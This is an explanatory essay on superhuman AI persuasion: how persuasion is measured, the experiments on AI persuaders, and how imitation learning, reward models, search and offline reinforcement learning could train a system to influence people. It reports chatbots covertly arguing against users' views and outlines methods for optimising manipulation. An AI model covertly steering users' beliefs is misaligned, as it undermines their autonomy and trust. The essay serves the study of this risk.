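# Could AI become a superhuman persuader by learning from recorded human interaction and searching for what works?

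## What superhuman persuasion means and how persuasion is measured

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change what people believe, want or do clearly better than the best human persuaders can. Interest in it has grown with the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in vast amounts of human writing. One conjecture is that an AI system could become more persuasive than any human by learning from large records of human interaction, including video, and then searching for the behaviour that influences people most.

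Aristotle wrote about persuasion nearly 2,400 years ago, as Worthington notes in the textbook chapter *What is Persuasion?*, and social scientists have since run thousands of experiments on it. They have never agreed on how much there is to fear. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence from economics and neighbouring fields, contrasts the journalist Walter Lippmann, who in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, with later economists who argued that advertising can make markets work better by informing buyers. Early studies of American elections suggested that campaigns may persuade few people, since very few voters had switched parties after months of campaigning.

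### What counts as persuasion

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe says clear cases of persuasion have five features: the persuader intends to influence someone, the attempt succeeds, it works through communication, it changes the other person's state of mind, and that person has some freedom to refuse. In Worthington's example, stealing a roommate's textbook is not persuading her to lend it. Threatening to evict her unless she lends it is a borderline case, because she still has some choice. DellaVigna and Gentzkow study persuasion through messages, and exclude monetary incentives as well as outright coercion.

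Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. The persuader is the party that tries to do this, and the persuadee is the person it tries to persuade. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, and it counts as persuasion here whenever it works through communication.

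This definition leaves out O'Keefe's requirement of intent because philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion and deception by such models, point out that researchers can instead ask which training or instructions produced the persuasive output. The effect on the persuadee is the same whether or not the model has intentions, and experimenters can measure that effect.

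Some writers define persuasion more broadly. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, includes building relationships, capturing attention and even discovering new ideologies or religions. Almost none of this has been studied in experiments.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

Researchers recruit people, usually online, and ask them to rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a persuader or a control group. The persuader argues for the statement in a conversation, while the control group chats about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design with ten British policy proposals. The persuasive chats lasted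 a median of 14 minutes, the control group talked to ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 after the persuasive chat, and from 40 to 41 after the neutral one. Agreement in the first group would probably have risen by 1 point without the persuasive chat, perhaps because people reconsider when they see the same question twice. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 14 − 1 = 13 percentage points (pp).

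Random assignment justifies the subtraction. If people chose their own group, those already wavering might prefer the persuasive chat, and changes they would have made anyway would look like its effect. When assignment is random and the sample is large, the groups start out alike on average. Researchers can then compare just the final ratings, which in the example gives the same 13 (54 − 41). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an experiment with 76,977 British adults. Analysts usually also adjust for the starting ratings to correct for small chance imbalances.

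An average effect of 13 pp could mean that everyone shifted by 13 points, or that about one person in eight went from total rejection to total agreement while the rest stayed put. Some researchers use the same unit for the share of people who end up on one side. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 pp, or roughly 13 more supporters in every hundred people. We can infer little from this figure about how far each person moved.

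The choice of unit can make one result look small or large. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly with people about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. One conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). On the five-point answer scale, the shift was 0.49 points, or about 12 points if that scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100. When the researchers treated one of their three questions as a ballot and counted only the yes votes, the effect was 21 percentage points.

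Economists often prefer a measure that asks how many of the people who could still change their minds did so. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give this "persuasion rate" as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

where y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would have acted without any message. In their example, reminders to vote raise turnout by 1 pp, which sounds feeble. But only 10 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. The rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 percent. The number needs care, since *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later mathematical analysis, shows that the usual formula often overstates the true rate.

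How informative a result is also depends on how long researchers wait before asking participants again, and on whether they measure changes in people's views at all. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of AI persuaders fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after five to ten months. AI companies have sometimes instead asked raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for assessing its o1 model largely this way, because how persuasive a message seems rarely matches how much it changes minds.

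### Four levels of ability

A figure in percentage points becomes a statement about skill only beside a human figure, and humans vary. Linch proposes four levels, and calls them crude:

- the median person;
- the median professional at the professional's own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation;
- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy;
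- genuinely superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch says that a system substantially better than Clinton at politics would reach the top level. It would not need "cognitive exploits", inputs that would hijack a person's thinking as malicious code hijacks a program. Doubts that such exploits are possible are therefore no objection to superhuman persuasion in this sense.

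The scale is hard to apply at its upper end because nobody has measured Bill Clinton's persuasiveness in percentage points. Experimenters can test only people they can hire, such as debating champions and professional fundraisers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Linch also doesn't specify how many respects count as "several". A system's level can depend on the setting. In the laboratory, Linch places the AI of mid-2026 between professionals and the best humans, but in the world at large, between the median person and professionals.

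In a stricter usage, superhuman persuasion means being clearly more persuasive than the best human persuaders at a stated task and in a stated setting. A claim that names neither the task nor the setting is too vague to test.

### Superhuman at what, and where

The political scientist James Druckman sorts persuasion research by actors, treatments, outcomes and settings, according to *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025). A finding about one combination of these may not hold for another. Five differences between combinations matter most for what "superhuman" means.

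The first is the task, because getting someone to agree with a policy differs from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured petition signing and similar acts as well as opinions, and found that AI conversations had sizable effects on the acts too. But effects on opinions and on actions can be uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information, which do well at shifting opinions, do less well at getting people to act. A system could therefore be the best in the world at one of these tasks but only ordinary at the other.

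Length of contact may matter just as much. Most experiments consist of one conversation, whereas a trusted adviser or a companion app has months. Velez and colleagues gave people a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. But 40 percent of the people in this stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the result is not good evidence that long contact weakens persuasion. It does show that an effect measured in one setting can be a very poor guide to the effect in another.

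Nearly all of this research uses typed text. Format affects persuasion even within text. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversing with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Rapport and a speaker's standing might help humans more face to face than in a chat window, though recent studies of political messages have found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text. The shortage of research beyond text is a problem for evaluating the conjecture that AI could learn persuasion from video, because a system trained on faces and voices would presumably show its advantage there.

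The stakes of an experiment also matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues had AI raise money for the charity Save the Children, the people it tried to persuade chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Giving away real money is a better test than a rating scale, but Linch doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound tell us much about larger donations. People may also be harder to persuade when the decision concerns a vote, medical care or their life savings.

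Finally, a claim of superhuman persuasion may concern one person or many. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes a system that persuades millions of people directly, whereas a human movement relies on the people it persuades to persuade others. Such a system could change opinion across a society quickly, even if no single conversation were unusually persuasive.

### Two hard cases

An AI may beat skilled debaters largely because it writes faster and at greater length. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters they had coached.

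If the debaters are the best there are, such a machine is superhuman at typed political argument, even if it understands people no better than they do and only writes faster. The definition concerns how far persuadees move, and nobody who used the system in earnest would slow it down. But the claim doesn't extend far beyond this setting. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so a human with a file of prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap, and in speech neither side can deliver 294 words in a second.

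A system that is only average in each chat could still win over more people than a brilliant human if it held a million chats at once. The fundraisers in the same experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so a million chats equals a hundred such careers. If the system won over 5% of people and a brilliant human won over 10%, the human would end a career with 1,000 converts and the system would have 50,000.

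That system has superhuman reach, but this doesn't make it a superhuman persuader in conversation. Its reach should be compared with an organisation's, since an election campaign with a television budget also speaks to millions. Chen and colleagues made roughly this comparison, treating persuasion as two steps in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. But chatbots can only persuade people who are willing to chat with them, and Chen and colleagues judged in 2025 that traditional methods were still much easier to scale.

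### How a machine could learn to persuade

Developers can teach a system a skill by giving it examples to copy or by scoring its attempts. In the first method, called imitation learning, they train a model to reproduce the behaviour found in recordings. Language models get some training in persuasion this way without anyone planning it because, as Jones and Bergen observe, their training text includes language that people wrote to persuade others. Developers can also do this deliberately, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round of their 2025 study.

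Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply an example of the right answer. Jones and Bergen note that researchers have trained systems this way to play Go and fly helicopters better than the researchers themselves could. For persuasion, the reward might be the rise in a persuadee's agreement. Offline RL learns from a fixed set of recordings without new trials, so the recordings have to show both what the persuader did and how each attempt turned out.

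Asking a real person to rate every attempt is slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score an attempt would get. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations. It predicted how much the persuadee's belief would change, based on the dialogue so far.

Best-of-n search uses such predictions to choose each reply. The system generates n candidates, the reward model ranks them, and the persuadee sees only the top one. The 2025 study used 12 candidates in one experiment and 20 in another. The process repeats at each turn and, unlike RL, leaves the underlying model unchanged. It can only choose among the replies the model produces, so ranking them helps little when they are nearly alike.

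## The argument that training and search would surpass human persuaders

The conjecture joins these methods together. A system would first reach ordinary human skill by imitating recordings, and then go beyond it through reinforcement learning or search. The argument that this would work has five premises:

1. Records of human interaction contain regularities about what moves people, and a model can learn them.
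2. Developers can score the success of an attempt cheaply enough to use the score as a reward.
3. Optimising that score finds behaviour more effective than that of the best humans.
4. The best humans leave room for improvement, so a better persuader would move the same people further.
5. The gain holds outside the training situation.

All five are empirical, but experiments can settle some better than others. One system that beat the best humans would prove that there had been room for improvement, but repeated failures wouldn't disprove it, because a better search might have succeeded.

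Some of the premises depend on others. If the best human persuaders are already as persuasive as words allow, optimisation can't find anything better. Optimisation also can't work without a usable score. But even if much stronger persuasion is possible, affordable training might never discover it. Multiplying the probabilities of all five premises as if they were independent will therefore underestimate the probability that all five are true.

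A system that beat every human at shifting survey answers might still lose its advantage in the outside world, once people talk to their friends or hear from a rival system.

If scoring were cheap enough, a system could learn persuasion purely by trial and error, without recordings. Recordings matter because trials with real people cost money, and a system that starts out as good as a competent salesperson needs fewer trials. There is some reason to think recordings contain patterns a system could use. *The Last Thirty Years*, an overview of data-driven research on behaviour, points out that researchers can now observe how millions of people respond to the same message. *Can AI and AI-Hybrids Detect Persuasion Skills?* derives measures of sales performance from the words, voices and body language in recorded video interviews.

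### Where the idea came from

A version of the argument was circulating on online forums about AI risk by 2020. It compared persuasion strategies to engines. A complicated engine beats a simple one only after engineers have refined it, and some strategies may likewise be useless until someone finds the variant that works on a particular kind of person. According to the argument, humans never have enough data and time to find these variants, but an AI system with access to millions of conversations might. To take an invented example, it might discover that raising a philosophical puzzle, challenging the person's answer and then changing the subject makes half of some group accept a related claim a week later, instead of a tenth.

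Simple statistics support the part about humans. Suppose that a different opening would raise the effect of one chatbot conversation from 0.36 standard deviations, the figure that Velez and colleagues found, to 0.40. Researchers who compare people's final ratings, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04² ≈ 9,800

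people for each opening, or nearly 20,000 conversations in all. That is about twice the career total of the fundraisers whom Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so a fundraiser could retire without ever finding out which opening was better. Organisations can learn more than individuals, and advertisers and election campaigns already run tests like this, but mostly on fixed messages.

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes set out the argument in more detail in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes thought persuasion suited machine learning because attempts are short, feedback is plentiful, and training could start by imitating proficient humans. She calculated that with $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a system and report their opinions, for a total of about 30 million ten-minute conversations.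 That is enough to repeat the comparison of two openings about 1,500 times, and a model that pooled what it learned across conversations would learn more than it could from separate tests.

Barnes was far from certain that it would work in time to matter. She set a demanding test for "highly competent persuasion": a person who knows that an AI may lie and fake its evidence talks to it for as long as they like, and has about an even chance of coming away trusting it more than other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15 percent chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 30 percent for AI companions with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner. She called the numbers "very made-up", and they are forecasts of which ability would come first, so we can infer little from them about whether such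 persuasion is possible at all.

By 2023 the worry had reached academic papers, such as *Artificial Influence*, and the heads of AI companies. In October of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, drew 3.7 million views. It gave no argument for the prediction and named no task or setting in which the prediction could be tested.

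A commenter on the blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that AI would surpass humans in mathematics and programming long before it surpassed them in persuasion, partly because evolution has already made humans good at persuading each other. The commenter doubted this guess, though, because language models were already somewhat persuasive. Altman and the commenter could both be right, because a system can be superhuman at mathematics without having superhuman general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI out-persuades expert humans in typed conversation gives Altman's prediction some support, at least in that setting.

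Altman's worry has since changed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a live interview from October 2025, he described a model that talks with the whole world, keeps learning from it and subtly convinces people of something without anyone intending it, whereas the conjecture assumes that someone sets out to optimise persuasion. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he found people hard to persuade and was less worried.

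### The analogy with Go

Much of the conjecture's plausibility comes from the history of AI in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Shulman summarised this history in a podcast interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, started from records of human games and then improved through reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead that mostly explores promising moves. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A later program, AlphaZero, learned without human games by playing against itself, and its games were soon better than any in the human record.

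A game-playing program can start by copying people and end up beating them. At first, its network has only imitated humans, so it proposes moves a strong human would probably make. The search plays these moves forward through the likely replies and counter-replies, and sometimes finds that a move the network had given a low probability leads to more wins. Training then makes the network propose that move more often, so the next search starts from better candidates, and nothing in this loop limits the program to human level.

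Playing against itself also meant AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength. This helped it learn because, as Shulman points out, a player who always wins or always loses can hardly tell good moves from bad ones.

In persuasion, recordings of human interaction would replace human games, and a change in the persuadee's opinion would count as a win. But the loop worked in Go because the game has features that persuasion lacks.

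A Go program has exact rules for computing the board after any sequence of moves, so it can look far ahead without making mistakes about the position. Nobody has such rules for conversation. Suppose a system predicts each of a person's replies correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will predict ten replies in a row correctly only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so long plans will often depend on replies the person doesn't give.

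A Go program can also determine with certainty, and at no expense, whether it has won. A persuader has to ask the other person, who may give a merely polite answer or return to their old view by the following week. Barnes thought opinions stated right after a conversation were a flawed reward for these reasons, and also because people don't always believe what they say they believe. Follow-up surveys help, but they cost more and the answers arrive late.

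Persuasion also allows fewer repeated trials than Go. A Go program can return to the same position as often as its developers can pay for the computing, but nobody can have the same first conversation with the same person twice, because the first attempt changes the person. Societies change too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's objection that humans, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and push back. It replies that if powerful historical figures could persuade people despite this, so could a superintelligent AI. This answer is weak because those figures show only what the most successful humans have achieved, and the conjecture is that AI could go further.

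Finally, a Go program can train against a copy of itself because both players have the same task. But two language models that practised persuading each other would learn what persuades language models, which may or may not persuade people.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A good reply to much of this is that language models can already approximately simulate people. They learned from writing that includes people's answers to arguments, so a developer can give a model a description of a person and the conversation so far, and have it write what that person would probably say next. *Types of Work in Automated Persuasion*, a researcher's overview of the field, has a category for "simulative" systems, which predict how a given person or population will respond.

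A simulated persuadee would give developers some of the advantages they had with Go. The persuader could test a reply by simulating the next several turns of the conversation. Developers could ask the simulated person's opinion at almost no cost, then reset the conversation and rerun it a million times. They could also simulate thousands of different people so that the persuader didn't learn to persuade only one.

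But search finds replies the simulator overrates as readily as it finds persuasive ones. Suppose the simulator's errors are as large as the real differences in persuasiveness between replies, and unrelated to them. Then, on average, only half of the top-scoring reply's apparent advantage will be real, because error contributed as much to its high score as quality did.

An advantage half as large may still be valuable. A developer could also test the winning replies on real people and use the results to correct the simulator, so even an imperfect simulator could save a lot of money. Consistent errors would do more damage than random ones. If long lists of facts persuaded simulated people more easily than real people, further search would mainly produce longer lists.

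### How much skill persuasion allows

Even a perfect simulator would be of little use if there were few better ways to persuade people than those humans already use. Any attentive adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman at it. Chess and Go have a much higher skill ceiling, and a small group of players beats everyone else.

Some sceptics think persuasion has a fairly low ceiling, because social life is noisy and people resist being moved against their will. They argue that most famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that happened to suit them, and that we have no good examples of someone who succeeded repeatedly in different political environments. They also argue that, past a modest level of skill, salespeople's results depend mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

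This argument confuses noisy results with a low ceiling on skill. Luck decides many single hands of poker, yet strong players reliably beat weak ones over thousands of hands. Noise makes good persuasion hard to recognise and therefore slow to learn, which is a bigger problem for a fundraiser with 10,000 conversations than for a system with 30 million. The shortage of obvious human geniuses at persuasion is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling, since humans may never have come near it. Nor is it evidence that the ceiling is high.

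Barnes took what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given plenty of time and plenty of information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible. She expected this bound to be quite high. Hardly anyone gets such treatment today, because brilliant persuaders are few and busy. An AI system could give it to everyone, and might then move people further than the best humans now do, even if it were no more skilled.

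The sceptics have a better case about mass persuasion than about private conversation. Everyone in an audience hears the same speech, so a line that pleases some listeners may annoy others, and the best compromise may be only slightly better than what a good campaign already uses. In a private conversation, the persuader can choose whatever suits that one person.

Suppose three persuaders with different styles each win over a fifth of people, with no overlap. A system that could imitate all three, and could tell who would respond to which style, would win over 60 percent, three times as many as any one of them, without inventing a new technique. But if the same fifth of people gave in to all three persuaders, the system would gain nothing by combining their styles.

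How well this answers the sceptics depends on how much people differ in what persuades them and whether a system can detect those differences in time to use them. The advantage Hackenburg and colleagues measured doesn't help settle either question, because a system can supply more information more quickly without knowing anything about the person it is talking to.

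## What recordings and video of human interaction can teach a model

A system that adapts to each person must first learn how people differ and how those differences show in conversation. The first premise of the conjecture is that a model can learn from recordings what persuades people. Existing recordings show a great deal about how people behave in conversation, but much less about what changes their minds.

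### Collections of filmed interaction

Between June 2024 and May 2025, Meta and its contractors filmed pairs of people talking in ten American cities. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which contains 4,065 hours of interaction among 4,284 people, more than any of the twelve earlier collections the paper compares it with. In nearly all the pairs, both people were in the same room. They talked for two to ten minutes at a time in response to written prompts, such as one about a time when someone had criticised them unfairly. Professional actors account for about a third of the hours, because some behaviour, such as bullying or aggressive bargaining, rarely occurs in a laboratory.

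CANDOR, an older collection, consists of video calls that pairs of strangers in the United States made in 2020. Agrawal and colleagues report that it has 850 hours of calls from 1,454 participants. The researchers who collected it set no topic and asked people to imagine they had just met at a social event, according to *The Relationship Between Surprisal and Prosodic Prominence in Conversation Reflects Intelligibility‐Oriented Pressures*, a speech study that uses the calls.

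Nobody built these two collections to study persuasion. Meta's moderators were supposed to prevent overt political debate, and the contractors were supposed to cut any that still occurred. A few of the acted scenes come closer to persuasion, including one in which a citizen takes concerns about a zoning law to a city councillor. But the prompts told the citizen to be humble and the councillor to be decisive, so they may have shaped the ending more than the arguments did.

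Filmed games contain far more deliberate persuasion. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, players receive secret roles, the werewolves lie about theirs, and after a discussion everyone votes on whom to eliminate. *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) collected 199 such games, about 22 hours of video, mostly from YouTube. Annotators labeled any use of six strategies in 26,647 utterances: declaring one's identity, accusing, questioning, calling for action, defending someone or offering evidence.

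Researchers have also collected recordings of people selling things. The sales-interview study mentioned earlier, *Can AI and AI-Hybrids Detect Persuasion Skills?*, used 195 videos in which a student tried to sell something to a buyer played by a company representative. Judges from industry supplied 1,752 evaluations, according to the Wisconsin School of Business's *Fewer headaches, better candidates*. The economists Hu and Ma studied more than 1,100 videos that start-up founders had submitted to a business accelerator, a programme that invests in young companies.

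### What a model can pick up from video

In 2016, researchers at MIT trained a system on 600 hours of television and online video to predict whether two people on screen were about to hug, kiss, shake hands or high-five. Today's multimodal language models, which take in images and often sound as well as text, can answer open-ended questions about a filmed conversation. Other models can generate one participant's side of the conversation, including their movements.

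Suppose a seller names a price, and the buyer waits two seconds, looks down and says "right" in a flat voice. A transcript contains only the word "right", which might mean agreement. To capture the rest, developers use software that transcribes the words with start and end times, which give the length of the pause. The software also measures the pitch and loudness of the voice, and tracks the eyes, face and joints from frame to frame. Once these measurements are aligned in time, a model can learn from the order of events, such as whether the buyer looked down before or just after hearing the price, which probably changes what the look means.

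Training can then work much as it does for a language model. Developers turn short slices of speech and movement into codes, hide what one person does next, and train the model to predict it from what both people have done so far. The recording contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. A model that predicts well has learned some patterns of conversation, such as when listeners nod and how long people tend to hesitate before refusing.

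Agrawal and colleagues trained models of this sort on Meta's recordings. Their main model takes audio of both speakers and generates facial expressions and body movements, including a listener's nods and smiles. Another version also takes in one person's visible behaviour, so it can return a smile or follow a gaze. *DyaPlex* (2026) used 3,435 hours of the same recordings to train a model whose body movements fit both the speech and the partner's movements. The tests in that work measure how realistic the movement is and how well it matches the speech. A model could get a perfect score by moving as an ordinary person would, and still be no more persuasive than an ordinary person.

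Models have had more trouble interpreting video than imitating movement. When Lai and colleagues trained models to recognise the six strategies in the YouTube games, adding video to the words raised the average score by 0.2 to 2.2 points out of 100, depending on the language model. The biggest gains were on accusations, questions and calls for action, probably because players point at each other or raise their hands. The researchers used a ready-made model for recognising everyday actions and didn't adapt it to the games, so a better video model might have helped more.

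In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used many of the same games to test whether models could tell when players were lying. They labelled each statement true, false or neutral according to what the speaker knew at the time. With text alone, GPT-4o mini correctly labelled 39.4 percent of the true or false statements. Its errors were mostly statements it wrongly called neutral. Adding a still image barely changed the score, at 38.6 percent, and three images lowered it to 35.4 percent. Removing the earlier conversation lowered it to 13.4 percent.

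Newer models have surpassed GPT-4o mini over the past two years, and a few still images leave out most of what a face does in conversation. But models still rely heavily on words. *GRASP* (2026), a project that trains models to reason about gaze and gesture, notes that many multimodal models still depend disproportionately on their underlying language model. Newer tests are more specific about what a model should get from a scene. *PsycheMME* (2026), for example, separately tests whether a model can judge when to respond to someone in a video, what to say and what to do.

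The words may also carry most of the useful information. In *Can AI and AI-Hybrids Detect Persuasion Skills?*, what the student sellers said was the best predictor of their scores, although their body language and how well they adapted to the buyer also helped. We should be careful with the body language result because the judges scored the sellers against a set of criteria. If judges believe good sellers lean forward, a model will learn that leaning forward predicts high scores, whether or not leaning forward increases sales.

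### What the recordings leave out

To learn persuasion, a model needs to know what people believed before and after each conversation, and few recordings include this. The number of recordings is not the obstacle. Meta's collection contains 64,739 separate interactions, more than six times the number of conversations that a typical fundraiser in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had held in a career, but a fundraiser knows who donated.

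Some collections also record how people felt or what they thought of a conversation. Agrawal and colleagues had participants and trained annotators describe what people were feeling at striking moments, and why, but these descriptions cover only 4.74 hours, about 0.1% of the collection. After the CANDOR calls, people filled in questionnaires about the conversation and their partner. Researchers can use these to study what makes a conversation pleasant, as *Pink noise in dyads’ semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* does, but people may enjoy a conversation that doesn't change their opinions.

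The Werewolf games end in votes, which are closer to what a persuader cares about. Lai and colleagues tried to predict who would vote for whom from how often the two players had used each strategy and from the voter's starting role. Their model scored 54.7 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect prediction gets 100. It didn't have the words or the video and learned from fewer than 3,000 examples, so a model with both and more examples might do much better. Even then, a vote doesn't show whether the discussion changed the voter's mind, because nobody asked players at the start whom they suspected.

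Even if a company recorded the outcome of every sales call, it would not know what would have happened if the seller had tried something else, because each buyer heard only one pitch. Comparing calls in which sellers used a tactic with calls in which they didn't is subject to confounding, meaning that a seller's reason for choosing the tactic may also affect whether the buyer says yes.

In an invented example, some sellers act as though the buyer has already agreed and ask when to deliver. This tactic has no effect, but skilled sellers use it whenever they sense that a buyer is willing, and novices never use it.

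| Seller and buyer | Calls | Tactic used | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled seller, willing buyer | 500 | Yes | 350 |
| Skilled seller, reluctant buyer | 500 | No | 100 |
| Novice, willing buyer | 500 | No | 250 |
| Novice, reluctant buyer | 500 | No | 50 |

Sellers who ask for a delivery date make a sale in 350 of 500 calls, or 70 percent. The other 1,500 calls produce 400 sales, a rate of 27 percent. A model trained only on these totals would predict that asking for a delivery date more than doubles sales, and it would use the tactic on every buyer. If it otherwise sold as well as a skilled seller, it would sell to 45 percent of buyers, the same share as without the tactic.

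Labels showing which sellers were skilled and which buyers were willing wouldn't help the model here, because skilled sellers used the tactic in every call with a willing buyer. The company would have to create calls in which they didn't. If skilled sellers tossed a coin to decide whether to use the tactic with each willing buyer, they would use it in about 250 calls and leave it out of about 250, and they would make roughly 175 sales in each group.

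Confounding can also hide good tactics. If negotiators save their best argument for the most stubborn opponents, it will appear to fail more often than the arguments they use on everyone else.

Real claims about sales often have this problem. Gong, a company that records and analyses sales calls, examined 121,828 online meetings and found that webcams were used 41 percent more often in deals that closed than in deals that failed. It concluded that "Video Calls Close Deals." Video calls may help close deals, but buyers who are already interested may also be more willing to join one.

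Video could reduce confounding, which may be a better reason to want it than copying gestures. In the example, skilled sellers detected willingness, perhaps from the buyer's tone or posture. If a recording contains the same signs, and sellers sometimes depart from their usual habits, a model can compare buyers who seemed equally willing but were approached differently. A transcript loses many of those signs. But even perfect video leaves out what the seller learned before the call, for example from a friendly email.

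Some recorded conversations come with measures of belief. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after more than 16,000 typed conversations, though the UK AI Security Institute does not let them share most of the transcripts. But the researchers randomised only who did the persuading. The persuader chose each message after seeing how the other person had responded, so comparisons between messages are still confounded.

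### Why copying people tends to produce human-level skill

A model that imitated its recordings perfectly would do what the people in them did, about as often as they did it. If half of those people were poor persuaders, the model would persuade poorly about half the time. Developers can train it on only the most successful conversations, but this requires knowing which ones succeeded, and some will have succeeded by luck.

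A model that imitates people can still outperform the average person in the recordings, and occasionally all of them. People get tired and make mistakes, and if their mistakes differ, a model that always picks the most common response will avoid many of them. A model that has learned thousands of styles also has more to draw on than any one person. However, imitation trains a model to produce common responses, whether or not they work. If few or none of the people recorded tried the best approach, a good imitator would rarely or never try it either.

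Offline reinforcement learning uses the same recordings differently. Instead of copying each action, it estimates what the action is worth, including what it makes possible later. The estimate has to satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, a′ is the action the system would take there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the value of one situation depends on the value of the next, success in one recording can raise the value of an action that appears only in another.

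A system could combine parts of different recorded conversations into a plan that no seller in the recordings had carried out, which researchers call stitching. Suppose a company sells loft insulation. In one set of recordings, sellers ask householders how they coped last winter, and 60 percent mention heating bills, but the sellers change the subject and sell nothing. In another set, householders complain about their bills without prompting, sellers tell them about a government grant, and half of them buy. If a sale is worth 1 and we ignore the discount for delay, mentioning the grant to someone worried about bills is worth 0.5. Asking about last winter is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even though every recording that contains the question ended without a sale. The system could therefore ask about last winter and mention the grant to householders who bring up their bills.

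The calculation assumes that people who mention bills when asked are like people who bring them up themselves. They may well care less about bills, and then the plan would sell less than estimated. Offline RL therefore doesn't remove confounding. It can also badly overrate actions that rarely appear in the recordings, because there is little data to correct an optimistic guess. It then tends to pick the actions it overrates, as search with a flawed simulator does.

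### Learning to influence a partner in *Overcooked*

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) tested stitching on real people using a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. They can walk around, stand still, or pick things up and put them down.

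The researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn to influence a partner from recordings in which nobody had managed to. In their first experiment, they recorded 20 games in which pairs of people played normally. In 5 more games, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the partner didn't know this. Each game lasted 1,200 steps.

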